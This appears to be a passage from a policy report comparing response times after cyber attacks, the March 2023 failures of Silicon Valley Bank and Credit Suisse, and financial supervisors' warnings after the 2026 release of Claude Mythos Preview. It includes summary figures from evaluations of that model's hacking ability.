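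### SolarWinds: the accusation

The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a joint coordination group on 16 December, day 3 (Marañon, 2020, *Document*, Lawfare). CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* assigned the FBI to investigate the attackers, CISA to help the victims, and the intelligence office to gather what the intelligence agencies knew. The statement did not name a country.

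The group and the National Security Agency issued a second statement on 5 January 2021, day 23, that went further than the first. CISA's text of the statement described the attackers as "likely Russian in origin" and the operation as intelligence gathering. About 18,000 customers had received the compromised product, but the agencies had found further activity by the attackers at fewer than ten US government bodies. The television station KVIA reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and other senior officials had already pointed to Russia.

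The formal attribution came on 15 April, day 123, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the attribution. The United States sanctioned six Russian technology companies, expelled ten staff of the Russian mission in Washington and barred American financial institutions from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the issuer. The bond ban did not take effect until 14 June, to give banks time to adjust.

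The hundred days between the "likely" and "high confidence" attributions included a change of president, and people outside the government cannot tell how much of the delay came from the investigation. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), officials said President Biden had raised Russia's conduct with President Putin soon after taking office and had told Putin earlier that week that the measures were coming. Because the package also punished interference in the 2020 election, the announcement had to wait until the response to each grievance was ready.

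A reporter on the call asked why the United States was punishing espionage, which it also practises. Officials cited the scale of the operation, saying the SVR had gained the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. They had to justify treating this operation differently from ordinary spying, as well as prove who did it, which is why the legal and political work can outlast the investigation.

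### What the allies agreed to

Britain and Australia also blamed Russia on 15 April. The EU and NATO were more careful. NATO expressed support for the United States after its announcement, and Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg wrote that "all available evidence" pointed to Russian responsibility, according to FCW's *White House sanctions Russia over SolarWinds campaign, election interference* (2021).

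The EU's declaration, reproduced in *EU-erklæring om solidaritet med USA* (2021) from Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions an operation "which, the United States assesses, has been conducted by the Russian Federation". The EU repeated the American judgement without making its own. It expressed solidarity over the operation's effects, whereas earlier declarations had condemned attacks, a difference the Council on Foreign Relations noted at the time. Norway, which is not an EU member, joined the declaration on 22 April, day 130.

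EU officials agreed on the weak wording in eight days. *The limits of like-mindedness in cyberspace*, a paper from the Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano, traced the text through the agendas of the EU working party. Officials took it up on 18 March, day 95, and held their last meeting on it on 26 March. The declaration appeared 20 days later, on the day of the American announcement, which suggests that the EU was waiting for Washington. But its officials had an easier task than negotiating a true joint attribution, because no member state had to vouch for the evidence.

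### The order that followed

On 12 May 2021, day 150, Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which told federal agencies to strengthen their own security and began setting security standards for the software they buy. The order came five days after ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, but officials had already described its main contents on the April call and presented them as lessons from SolarWinds. By then, nine federal agencies that the SolarWinds attackers had compromised were introducing encryption, stronger login checks and better monitoring.

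The order relied on the government's buying power. Software companies sell largely the same products to everyone, so officials expected safer products for federal agencies to benefit buyers in other countries too. This could spread a standard abroad without a treaty, but only as fast as companies changed their products.

The order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose first review was supposed to cover the events behind SolarWinds, but the Board began with Log4j.

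### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. At a later White House briefing, Jeanette Manfra of the US Department of Homeland Security described the first day of the response. Her department heard of the problem from partners in the Asia-Pacific region, then from Europe. By mid-afternoon it had the major internet providers on the phone or in its operations room, and by nine in the evening more than 30 companies had joined its calls. It worked with them through the night to publish a technical alert. As in the informal exchanges that Chatham House describes, the participants shared information without having to wait for a diplomatic agreement.

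The American and British governments took seven months to formally blame North Korea, although it became the main suspect quickly. The security company Symantec connected the attack to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, in late May. According to SWP, American and British intelligence linked it to North Korea with moderate confidence in June. The formal accusation came on 18 December, day 220. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, told reporters the next morning that the government had wanted "to do it right and not to do it fast", and that the harm from a mistake would have outweighed the benefit of speed.

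Sources differ on how many countries made the accusation. Bossert listed Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan as having seen the American analysis and joined in the denunciation, for a total of six with the United States. Kenny, in *Case Studies in the Attribution of Cyber Operations to a State*, counts three that made the accusation themselves (the United States, Britain and Australia) and three that supported it (New Zealand, Denmark and Japan). Kenny's stricter count of three accusers is more useful here, because a government can endorse an ally's finding much more easily than it can defend one of its own.

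American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in September 2018, nine months after the public accusation. Their case drew on about 1,000 email and social media accounts.

The NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017 looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian tax software and spread to 65 countries, causing about $10 billion in damage. In January 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA blamed Russian military intelligence, but according to SWP, no evidence was published for that conclusion. The Five Eyes governments publicly blamed Russia in mid-February, about 233 days after the attack, and Denmark, Latvia, Sweden and Finland supported them.

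### Why European sanctions took three years

The EU first imposed sanctions for cyber attacks on 30 July 2020, 1,175 days after WannaCry and 1,129 days after NotPetya. SWP blames the delay on slow coordination, the need for unanimity and reliance on American and British intelligence. Those sanctioned can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, so officials need evidence they can defend.

Much of the wait arose because the EU had no legal framework for cyber sanctions until 17 May 2019, 735 days after WannaCry began. It then took another 440 days to use the framework. Comparing the full wait with the SolarWinds sanctions, which the United States announced on the day it named the SVR, therefore exaggerates the delay caused by negotiating among 27 governments. That delay was still substantial, since 440 days is a long time to agree on asset freezes and travel bans against people whom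 allies had accused years before.

SWP recommends letting a qualified majority of EU member states approve cyber sanctions. That would stop a single government from blocking them, but it would not give the EU better intelligence.

### Microsoft Exchange

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called Hafnium. CISA issued an emergency directive the next day. The intrusions reached tens of thousands of machines, many in small organisations that no federal directive covered. In April, the US Justice Department used a court order to enter victims' computers and remove the attackers' malware. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) calls the order unprecedented. Again, containment did not have to wait for a diplomatic accusation.

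Microsoft offered its own attribution on day 0, but governments did not make their accusation until 19 July, day 139. The Five Eyes governments blamed the Chinese state or hackers working for it. The Council of the EU's *China* (2021) said only that the activity had been "undertaken from the territory of China", and urged the Chinese authorities to act against it. A country can host hackers without directing them, so member states that did not want to accuse Beijing could accept this wording.

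Real Instituto Elcano checked which member states then backed the declaration on their official Twitter accounts. Nine of the 27 said nothing there, although they had agreed to the common text.

| Intrusion | Day 0 | Formal attribution | Governments making the accusation | Others in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Day 220 | US, Britain, Australia, by Kenny's count | New Zealand, Denmark, Japan; the White House also listed Canada |
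| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | About day 233 | Five Eyes | Denmark, Latvia, Sweden, Finland |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | Day 123 | US, with at least Britain and Australia | EU and NATO |
| Exchange | 2 March 2021 | Day 139 | Five Eyes | EU, which blamed activity from Chinese territory |

All four count as coordinated, but the accusations were parallel action because each government published its own. The EU's declarations were joint texts but did not accuse a government. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, run by a European research project that records cyber incidents, also finds that joint attributions by several states are "exceptionally rare".

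### Whether attribution has become faster

The two attributions of 2021 took an average of 131 days, against about 227 for the two attacks of 2017. Four cases cannot establish a trend, especially when the later two were mainly espionage and the earlier two caused indiscriminate damage. Two cases from Ukraine offer some further evidence that attribution became faster. In February 2022, the American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for an attack on Ukrainian bank websites within three days. The EU and its allies took 75 days, until 10 May, to blame Russia for disabling Viasat's satellite network on 24 February. Western governments were then publicising an unusual amount of intelligence about Russia, so these cases are better evidence of how fast attribution can be when leaders want it than of ordinary practice.

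Larger datasets exist, but none yields a good median for official attributions. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that started between 2000 and 2024. In EuRepoC's tracker, most attributions come within four months of an incident's start, but these include security companies' reports and hackers' own claims of responsibility as well as government statements. Official and legal attributions take longer.

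The tracker also measures time from the start of an incident rather than from its public disclosure. SolarWinds customers had been receiving tampered updates since spring 2020, so by that measure the American attribution took more than a year.

EuRepoC reports that the average time to attribution is falling, but part of the fall may only reflect how recent the later attacks are. Attacks from 2017 have had years to be attributed, and late attributions raise that year's average. Any recent attacks that will take years to attribute are not yet counted. A fair comparison would use the share of each year's attacks that were officially attributed within a fixed period, such as six months.

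There is better evidence that governments publicly accuse each other of cyber operations more often than they used to. Such accusations were relatively rare before 2014, according to *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, which CFR acknowledges is incomplete. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) examined 164 official attributions by the United States (109), Germany (32), Australia (17) and Japan (6), and found that the four countries increasingly coordinated with others. Practice could make attribution faster, but more coordination could also slow it down.

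*Strategic Publicity* (Lee, 2021) examined the timing of American attributions from 2010 to 2020. It found no systematic effect from relations with the accused country, domestic politics or earlier accusations by private companies. Two case studies suggested that timing depended instead on the habits and needs of the agency making the attribution. If that is right, a company naming the attacker on day 0, as Microsoft did, is no reason to expect a quick official statement.

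### The cases nobody named

All these figures cover only attacks that somebody chose to attribute. Eichensehr (2020), a legal scholar, accepts that politics may largely determine which attributions become public. One reason, according to *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, is that a government that accuses another comes under pressure to follow up with sanctions or indictments, so it may prefer to say nothing. Such cases have no attribution date and are therefore missing from any average.

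Measured response times can leave out earlier failed requests, as Poland's experience in 2021 shows. In June, hackers published emails from the account of the prime minister's chief of staff, and Polish officials linked the wider campaign, known as Ghostwriter, to Russia. Poland asked the EU for a response. According to Real Instituto Elcano, the working party may have discussed the matter three times, but the EU took no action. A Commission official told *Politico* that Poland's information had added little. In September, shortly before its federal election, Germany asked for a response to the same campaign, and the EU issued a declaration nine days after the working party took up the request. Timing the EU's response from Poland's request instead of Germany's adds about three months.

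The EU continues to rely on the victim's own judgement of who was responsible. In a 2025 statement about an attack on the Czech foreign ministry, it expressed solidarity with Czechia and reported that Czechia had blamed a group associated with China's Ministry of State Security. *Cyber* (2025), from Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, reproduces the statement.

Eichensehr would require governments to publish enough evidence for others to check their accusations. That would make the public record more trustworthy, but governments would need longer to decide what they could safely release, and they might leave more attacks unattributed. The four delays in the table are therefore estimates of how long governments take when they decide to accuse someone, not of how likely they are to make an accusation.

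## Emergency action by central banks and bank supervisors in March 2023

Supervisors of a failing bank have to act before it next opens for business, whereas governments can wait months before accusing a foreign intelligence service. In March 2023, two banks with operations in many countries failed within ten days of each other. They were Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), an American bank for technology companies, and Credit Suisse, a Zurich-based bank on the Financial Stability Board's list of banks important to the global financial system.

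Both banks suffered runs. A bank lends or invests most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay them all at once. Customers who fear it will fail have a reason to withdraw before others do, and their withdrawals can cause it to fail.

Authorities used four tools that month:

- Resolution is a legal procedure for a failing bank, outside ordinary bankruptcy. An authority takes control, makes investors bear losses and keeps essential services running.
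- A deposit guarantee is a promise to repay customers up to a limit if their bank fails. In 2023 the limit was $250,000 in the United States and £85,000 in Britain.
- Emergency lending is a central bank's loan to a bank that cannot borrow enough elsewhere, usually secured on the bank's assets.
- A swap line is an agreement between two central banks to exchange currencies and reverse the exchange later. It lets the European Central Bank, for example, lend dollars to European banks, although only the Federal Reserve can create them.

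Only the swap line needs a foreign partner. A government can use resolution, guarantees and emergency lending without asking anyone abroad, because they rely on national law and usually on national money.

### Silicon Valley Bank: 62 hours

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. Bailey (2023), the governor of the Bank of England, explained in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that SVB would probably have lost no cash on the bonds if it had held them to maturity. But it had to sell them to repay depositors.

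On 8 March the bank announced that it was selling $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, according to the California regulator's order closing the bank on 10 March. Day 0 here is 9 March, when the run became public. Counting from the 8 March announcement would add one day to each response time.

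At about 5pm UK time on Friday 10 March, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and winds up failed banks, announced it had taken charge of SVB. According to the Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024), British officials had spent the day preparing with the FDIC for the failure of SVB's British subsidiary, which relied on its parent for technology, including payment systems. At 11pm the Bank of England said it intended to ask a court to put the subsidiary into insolvency.

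Cull (2026), in *Being ready for cross-border resolution*, an article for the Bank of England, calculates that if the bank had been put into insolvency, the deposit guarantee would have covered £306 million of the £6.7 billion still deposited there. Many of the customers were technology companies that might not have survived waiting for the rest of their money.

Several possible buyers came forward after the announcement, and by Saturday evening a sale looked feasible. At 7am on Monday 13 March, 62 hours after the FDIC's announcement, the Bank of England announced that it had transferred the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The Bank of England's *Statement on Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the transfer did not need the consent of the shareholder or the customers. HSBC made the only bid that required no public money, but the government had to change the law to give the acquired bank a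 lasting exemption from some of the rules that separate everyday banking from riskier business.

On Sunday evening, 12 March, a few hours before the British sale, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect all deposits at SVB, however large. The announcement also covered Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day.

The Federal Reserve also opened a lending facility, the Bank Term Funding Program, for banks with SVB's problem. It lent for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities, counting them at face value instead of their lower market price, so a bank could raise cash from its bonds without selling them at a loss.

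The three agencies issued what they called a joint statement, but all three are American, so this was a national action. Their emergency decisions are also harder to reconstruct than those made in Britain that weekend, because the Federal Reserve's (2023) review of SVB covers events only up to 8 March and leaves those decisions out.

Other countries dealt with SVB's branches on their own territory. Canada's supervisor took control of the Canadian branch on 12 March, and Germany's supervisor froze the German branch on 13 March. Including the United States and Britain, four countries had acted in parallel by day 3.

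### Credit Suisse: four days in public, five months in private

*Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA, attributes Credit Suisse's failure to repeated scandals, weak risk management and changes of strategy that the bank never carried through. Losses on bonds were not the cause, and Bailey told MPs that the bank's troubles had causes unrelated to SVB's. But the American failures accelerated the loss of confidence in Credit Suisse, according to the Expert Group on Banking Stability, which examined the crisis for the Swiss government.

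The best day 0 for the Credit Suisse emergency is 15 March, when the press reported that the bank's largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, had ruled out putting in more money. FINMA's figures show how withdrawals and official support developed over the week.

| Date in March 2023 | Deposits withdrawn (CHF billion) | Swiss action |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 13 | 1.6 | None announced |
| Tuesday 14 | 2.7 | None announced |
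| Wednesday 15 | 13.2 | FINMA and the Swiss National Bank promise liquidity if needed |
| Thursday 16 | 17.1 | The central bank lends CHF 48 billion; the government issues an emergency ordinance allowing further loans |
| Friday 17 | 10.1 | The central bank lends another CHF 20 billion |
| Sunday 19 | Bank closed | The authorities announce a takeover by UBS |
| Monday 20 | Outflows decline sharply | The central bank lends another CHF 100 billion |

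Neither the promise of money nor the first loan stopped the run on Credit Suisse. Withdrawals peaked on the day the central bank lent CHF 48 billion. FINMA judged that the bank would have become insolvent by midday without Friday's loan. Outflows slowed on Friday but were still CHF 10.1 billion, and they fell sharply only after UBS, a larger and healthier rival, agreed to buy the bank. The extra CHF 100 billion arrived at the same time and probably helped. The total of CHF 168 billion was the largest liquidity support ever given to a single bank, according to Cull.

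On Sunday morning Credit Suisse estimated that it needed about CHF 100 billion in cash to start the week safely. The government amended the ordinance it had issued three days earlier, and a small parliamentary committee, acting for the full parliament, approved CHF 109 billion of guarantees. At 7.30pm UBS, Credit Suisse and the Swiss authorities presented the takeover to the press.

The Swiss authorities arranged the rescue of Credit Suisse over four days in March 2023, but they had been preparing since the previous autumn. Speculation about the bank spread after a tweet on 1 October 2022, and customers withdrew CHF 138 billion by the end of the year, more than a third of their deposits. FINMA set up a crisis unit and brought in the American and British authorities. In early November, about 70 people from several countries spent a weekend examining how a resolution would affect the bank's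 accounts. From October, the authorities also had Credit Suisse prepare for a sale, though the bank set up a data room for buyers only after FINMA had intervened repeatedly.

The Swiss response was therefore fast, measured from 15 March, because the authorities had already been working on it in secret. A software fix can appear on the day a flaw becomes public for the same reason. The British authorities had less warning with SVB, although the Bank of England makes contingency plans for possible failures several times a year.

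### A joint text of four sentences

The joint action came at 10pm Swiss time on 19 March, two and a half hours after the press conference. The Federal Reserve's *Coordinated central bank action to enhance the provision of U.S. dollar liquidity* (2023) listed six participants, the central banks of the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area. The swap lines between them already existed. The central banks that were offering seven-day dollar loans to their own commercial banks agreed to offer them daily instead of weekly, from the next morning until at least the end of April.

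The four-sentence announcement did not address who would pay for Credit Suisse or require anyone to accept another country's judgement about a bank. It came quickly partly because the six central banks had settled the difficult questions, such as the terms of the swaps, years earlier.

| Action | Days from the SVB run (9 March) | Days from the Credit Suisse emergency (15 March) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
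| US closure of SVB; British insolvency plan | 1 | Does not apply | National |
| US guarantee and lending facility | 3 | Does not apply | National |
| Canada becomes the third country to act on SVB | 3 | Does not apply | Parallel |
| Sale of SVB's British subsidiary to HSBC | 4 | Does not apply | National |
| Takeover of Credit Suisse by UBS | 10 | 4 | National |
| Daily dollar operations by six central banks | 10 | 4 | Joint |

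Either count for the swap lines is defensible. The statement mentions strains in global funding markets without naming either bank, but its timing ties it much more closely to Credit Suisse.

Supervisors also cooperated without issuing joint statements. Each of the world's most important banks has a Crisis Management Group, in which the supervisors of its home country and of the main countries where it operates plan for its failure. Britain runs three such groups and belongs to 18 others. The Credit Suisse group met often from October 2022. SVB was too small to have a group, but the Bank of England and the FDIC worked together throughout that weekend to keep the British subsidiary's American computer systems available, because a sale would have been of little use if customers could not make payments on Monday.

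After the Swiss press conference, several foreign authorities published statements about what the takeover meant for Credit Suisse's local business. FINMA considered these statements especially important in Asia, where markets open first. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve issued a statement of support separate from the swap line announcement, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Central Banks Announce Coordinated Effort to Increase Liquidity* (2023).

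### The plan that Switzerland did not use

After the financial crisis of 2008, governments had agreed that large banks should fail through resolution, not at taxpayers' expense. Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, and on 19 March the orders were ready to sign. Under the plan, FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, written off the riskiest bonds and turned other bonds into shares, which would have added about CHF 73 billion to the bank's capital. It would also have replaced the chair of the board.

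The plan depended on foreign cooperation. Credit Suisse had issued some of its bonds under English law, so a Swiss order to turn them into shares would have legal force in Britain only if the Bank of England recognised it. The Bank first had to judge whether the Swiss action was broadly comparable to a British resolution, and then obtain the Treasury's approval. It had recognised a foreign action only once before, for a Ukrainian bank in 2021, and that case was not urgent. In the United States and Japan, courts decide on recognition.

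By March the foreign authorities were prepared. FINMA had sent them the planned measures in German and English on 18 March, and according to Cull the Bank of England was getting ready to announce its recognition of the resolution at the same time as the Swiss announced it. The Swiss government then chose the takeover instead, and FINMA explained it in detail to the wider group of foreign supervisors only after the press conference.

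FINMA gives several reasons for choosing a takeover by UBS over resolution. Customers trusted UBS but might not have trusted a Credit Suisse that the state had just restructured. Resolution would have added capital but no cash, so the central bank would have had to lend anyway. If the takeover had failed, the bonds could still have absorbed losses, but a failed resolution would have left only bankruptcy. Nobody had ever put a bank of this kind through resolution.

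The last of these reasons is troubling because it would apply to the first use of any such plan. Only months earlier, Credit Suisse had received full marks for its resolution planning, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). The Expert Group accepted that the takeover had quickly fixed a precarious situation, but thought it raised questions about whether the rules for large banks were workable. According to Wenger (2025), in *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*, a parliamentary committee later credited the merger with helping to prevent a global financial crisis, though this cannot be tested because the resolution plan was never used.

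Authorities used the contacts and data from their resolution planning to arrange UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse. UBS could obtain foreign approvals later, before the merger took effect on 12 June, whereas a resolution would have needed several governments to act within hours. A government short of time has good reason to choose a national solution, if one is available, over a better coordinated one.

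### The dispute over the bonds

As part of the takeover, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off CHF 16.5 billion of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which alarmed investors elsewhere. Investors who buy these bonds accept that they can lose everything if the bank gets into serious trouble. Shareholders normally lose their money first, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion, while the AT1 holders got nothing.

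FINMA replied that the contracts allowed a write-off if the state gave extraordinary support, and that the bonds had worked as designed. The EU's banking authorities and the Bank of England quickly distanced themselves, saying in separate statements on 20 March that shareholders would bear losses first under their rules. Bailey told MPs that the order in which investors lose money was "a cardinal principle" in Britain, according to FXStreet's *Bailey speech* (2023). The sale of SVB's British subsidiary had followed that order. The Bank of England wrote off £322 million of AT1 instruments, but the American parent also lost all its shares in the subsidiary.

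The Americans and the British also disagreed about protecting depositors. In his letter, Bailey criticised the American decision to protect SVB's deposits above $250,000, according to The Independent. Such a guarantee can lead depositors in other countries to expect the same from their own governments. Britain didn't have to decide whether to offer one because HSBC took on all the subsidiary's deposits.

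The Swiss courts have still not settled the bond dispute. About 2,500 holders had appealed by the end of 2023, and in October 2025 a Swiss court annulled the write-off. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) says the decision could cost UBS billions or nothing. *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (Corriere del Ticino, July 2026) reports that an American appeals court rejected a suit by AT1 holders against Switzerland, ruling that the state had acted as a regulator and not as a market participant.

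Switzerland's highest court has also backed the government's use of emergency powers in the Credit Suisse rescue. One ruling limited the state's liability (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). Bilanz interpreted the court's view of those powers as broad but not unlimited (*Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht*, 2026). In October 2026 the court upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse staff bonuses, but the AT1 case was still pending, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

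Emergency law let the Swiss government skip the usual procedures in March 2023, and Switzerland reached its decision in four days. The law could not remove investors' right to challenge that decision afterwards, and Switzerland has spent more than three and a half years defending it.

### Was it a technology shock?

An announcement about bond losses started the run on SVB in March 2023. No technology changed that month, and people had been moving money by phone for years, so this was not strictly a technology shock. This report includes the case because it shows how fast authorities can move, and because many officials believe that technology changed the speed of the run.

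Bailey called SVB's collapse the fastest since Barings in 1995 (Plummer, 2023, *Silicon Valley Bank collapse was fastest since Barings in 1995*). SVB's British subsidiary lost 30% of its deposits on 10 March alone. The Bank of England says that instant electronic access and speculation on social media made the American run worse, and FINMA describes what happened at Credit Suisse as a "digital bank run".

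Some statistical evidence supports this view. Anthony Cookson, a finance professor, and four colleagues found that American banks with more discussion on Twitter before the run lost more of their stock market value during it. This held after they allowed for differences in bond losses and uninsured deposits, and the effect was larger at banks with those weaknesses. But share prices are an indirect measure of withdrawals. People also tweet more about a bank when it is in trouble, a problem the researchers partly addressed by using discussion from before the run.

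The rival explanation is that SVB's depositors had unusually good reasons to leave. Erica Jiang and three other economists calculated in 2023 that about 10% of American banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB, and about 10% had less capital. SVB was more unusual in its reliance on uninsured funding, since only 1% of banks relied on it more heavily. A large loss at the bank could frighten a customer with $5 million in an account that the government insures only up to $250,000, even without rumours on Twitter.

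The Bank of England published daily accounts of the British subsidiary, which help to separate the two explanations. On 9 March, when the American parent lost about a quarter of its deposits, the subsidiary lost only 2%. The next day its customers withdrew £2.9 billion. Almost all of that came from accounts that allowed immediate withdrawal, which shrank by 57%. A phone makes withdrawing easier only when the customer's contract allows it, and accounts that required notice or had a fixed term shrank by less than 1%.

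The guarantee would have covered less than 5% of the subsidiary's remaining deposits, which fits the uninsured-deposits explanation. But the subsidiary did not hold its parent's unhedged bonds, and it met every withdrawal request that Friday. Its customers withdrew their money because the parent was failing, which they learned within hours.

Credit Suisse is weaker evidence for the digital explanation. Its customers also had phones and social media, but on its worst day, 16 March, it lost roughly 7% of the deposits it had held at the end of 2022, far less than SVB lost in a day. The 1995 collapse of Barings is also hard to blame on smartphones, because one trader's losses caused it and hardly anybody banked online then.

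The losses and the uninsured deposits best explain which banks suffered runs. Most banks offered similar mobile apps and did not fail. Technology probably explains some of the runs' speed, because customers who had already decided to leave could learn the news and act on it in the same hour. The speed matters to supervisors even if technology was not the cause. FINMA concluded that resolution plans must allow for faster runs and that authorities should rehearse the plans regularly.

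### Money cannot patch software

Some of what worked in March 2023 would also help after a cyber shock. Central banks could use the swap lines quickly because the agreement already existed, just as the EU's network of cyber response teams had an emergency procedure before Log4j. Officials who had planned together for months could call each other at the weekend. The Bank of England announced an insolvency that it could still replace with a sale if a buyer appeared. Similarly, an agency responding to a software flaw can tell people to disconnect a product immediately and relax the order later, as CISA did after SolarWinds.

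A credible promise of money, the main tool against a bank run, would not stop an attacker from exploiting a security flaw. It can end a run, sometimes before anybody pays out, because a run depends partly on what depositors believe. A central bank can also create as much of its own currency as it needs, even on a Sunday night. Fixing a security flaw takes a working repair, which no authority can create on demand and which each owner still has to install.

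A bank failure also involves fewer decision-makers. A failing bank has a home supervisor with power over it, and in March 2023 a few dozen officials could decide what happened to one in a weekend. A flaw in PHP affects millions of servers whose owners answer to no single authority, and the volunteers who maintain the language hold no licence that a supervisor could threaten to revoke. Banks close at weekends, which gave the British and Swiss authorities two days without new withdrawals, whereas attackers can exploit a software flaw on any day.

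A cyber attack could start a run, for instance by stopping a large bank's payments and making customers fear for their savings. Emergency lending would help with the cash shortage. But the 2023 rescues relied on accurate records. Credit Suisse could estimate by Sunday morning how much money it needed, and the Bank of England valued SVB's subsidiary over the weekend before selling it. If attackers had corrupted those records, a central bank could still lend, but it would not know how much the bank needed or what its collateral was worth. A buyer like HSBC would also have little reason to agree to a purchase by Monday.

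## Warnings by financial supervisors after Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, no bank was failing because of it and nobody had reported an attack that used it, so the emergency tools of March 2023 were of no use to financial supervisors. Supervisors could call bankers to a meeting or send them a warning, and authorities in nine jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, did one or both over the next five months.

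Financial supervisors' response to Claude Mythos Preview is the closest precedent for another jump in AI cyber capability. Heartbleed and Log4j were each a flaw in one piece of software, so an alert could include the specific patch to install. Mythos Preview made it faster and cheaper to find flaws in almost any software, so supervisors had no single patch to recommend.

### What the model could do

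The best early evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems. The institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* on 13 April, day 6. The evaluation covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

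The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, which are closer to those of a large bank.

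Other tests measured how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) reports results for 898 tasks built from real flaws. Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120 and Opus 4.6 for 15. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse, on 23 April (day 16). Most supervisors issued their warnings after that date, when a model with roughly comparable skills was already on the market.

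### Who knew before the announcement

Anthropic has said that it discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials before the release, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bloomberg gave no dates for those talks, so it is unknown how much notice the officials had.

Britain may have had advance notice too. The AI Security Institute received early access to the model, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, though "early" could mean before the announcement or only ahead of the general public. The institute published results from repeated long tests within six days of the announcement, so it must have had the model by the first days at the latest. On 30 March, eight days before the announcement, Britain's NCSC published an article on why defenders needed to be ready for frontier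 AI, meaning the most advanced models. The timing suggests the NCSC may have known about Mythos Preview, but it had reason to write the article anyway, because the institute had been measuring the cyber skills of AI models since 2023.

The US government is the only one known to have had advance notice. Its response on day 0 therefore partly reflects its talks with Anthropic and is a poor guide to how fast US officials would react to a model that surprised them.

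### The first 146 days

The dates below come from the authorities' own documents where possible. The dates for Japan, South Africa, Hong Kong and Singapore come from the documents that Crisanto and colleagues list, and the dates for the first American and Canadian meetings come from Bloomberg.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Meeting with the heads of the largest banks |
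| 3 | 10 April | Bank of Canada | Meeting with major banks and financial firms |
| 3 or later | Date unknown | Bank of England | Planned meeting with bank and insurance executives |
| 8 | 15 April | FSB members | Discussion of the model |
| 17 | 24 April | Japan's finance ministry, financial regulator and central bank | Minister reports a meeting of officials and firms |
| 17 | 24 April | South Africa's Prudential Authority | Written warning to the financial sector |
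| 23 | 30 April | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) | Letter on AI that mentions Mythos |
| 31 | 8 May | Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Open letter on frontier AI and cyber threats |
| 38 | 15 May | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and UK Treasury | Joint statement |
| 42 | 19 May | G7 finance ministers and central bank governors | Communiqué that mentions frontier AI |
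| 44 | 21 May | New York State Department of Financial Services | Two letters to firms |
| 45 | 22 May | Japan's financial regulator and central bank | Formal request to financial institutions |
| 56 | 2 June | Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Circular to banks |
| 79 | 25 June | European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | Adopts a warning |
| 91 | 7 July | ESRB | Publishes the warning |
| 91 | 7 July | European Central Bank | Letter to the chief executives of large banks |
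| 91 or later | Date unknown | EU supervisory authorities | Statement supporting the ESRB |
| 112 | 28 July | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Task force with the banking association |
| 146 | 31 August | FSB chair | Letter to the G20 |
| Unknown | By September | Canada's bank supervisor | Bulletin on frontier AI |

### Meetings came first

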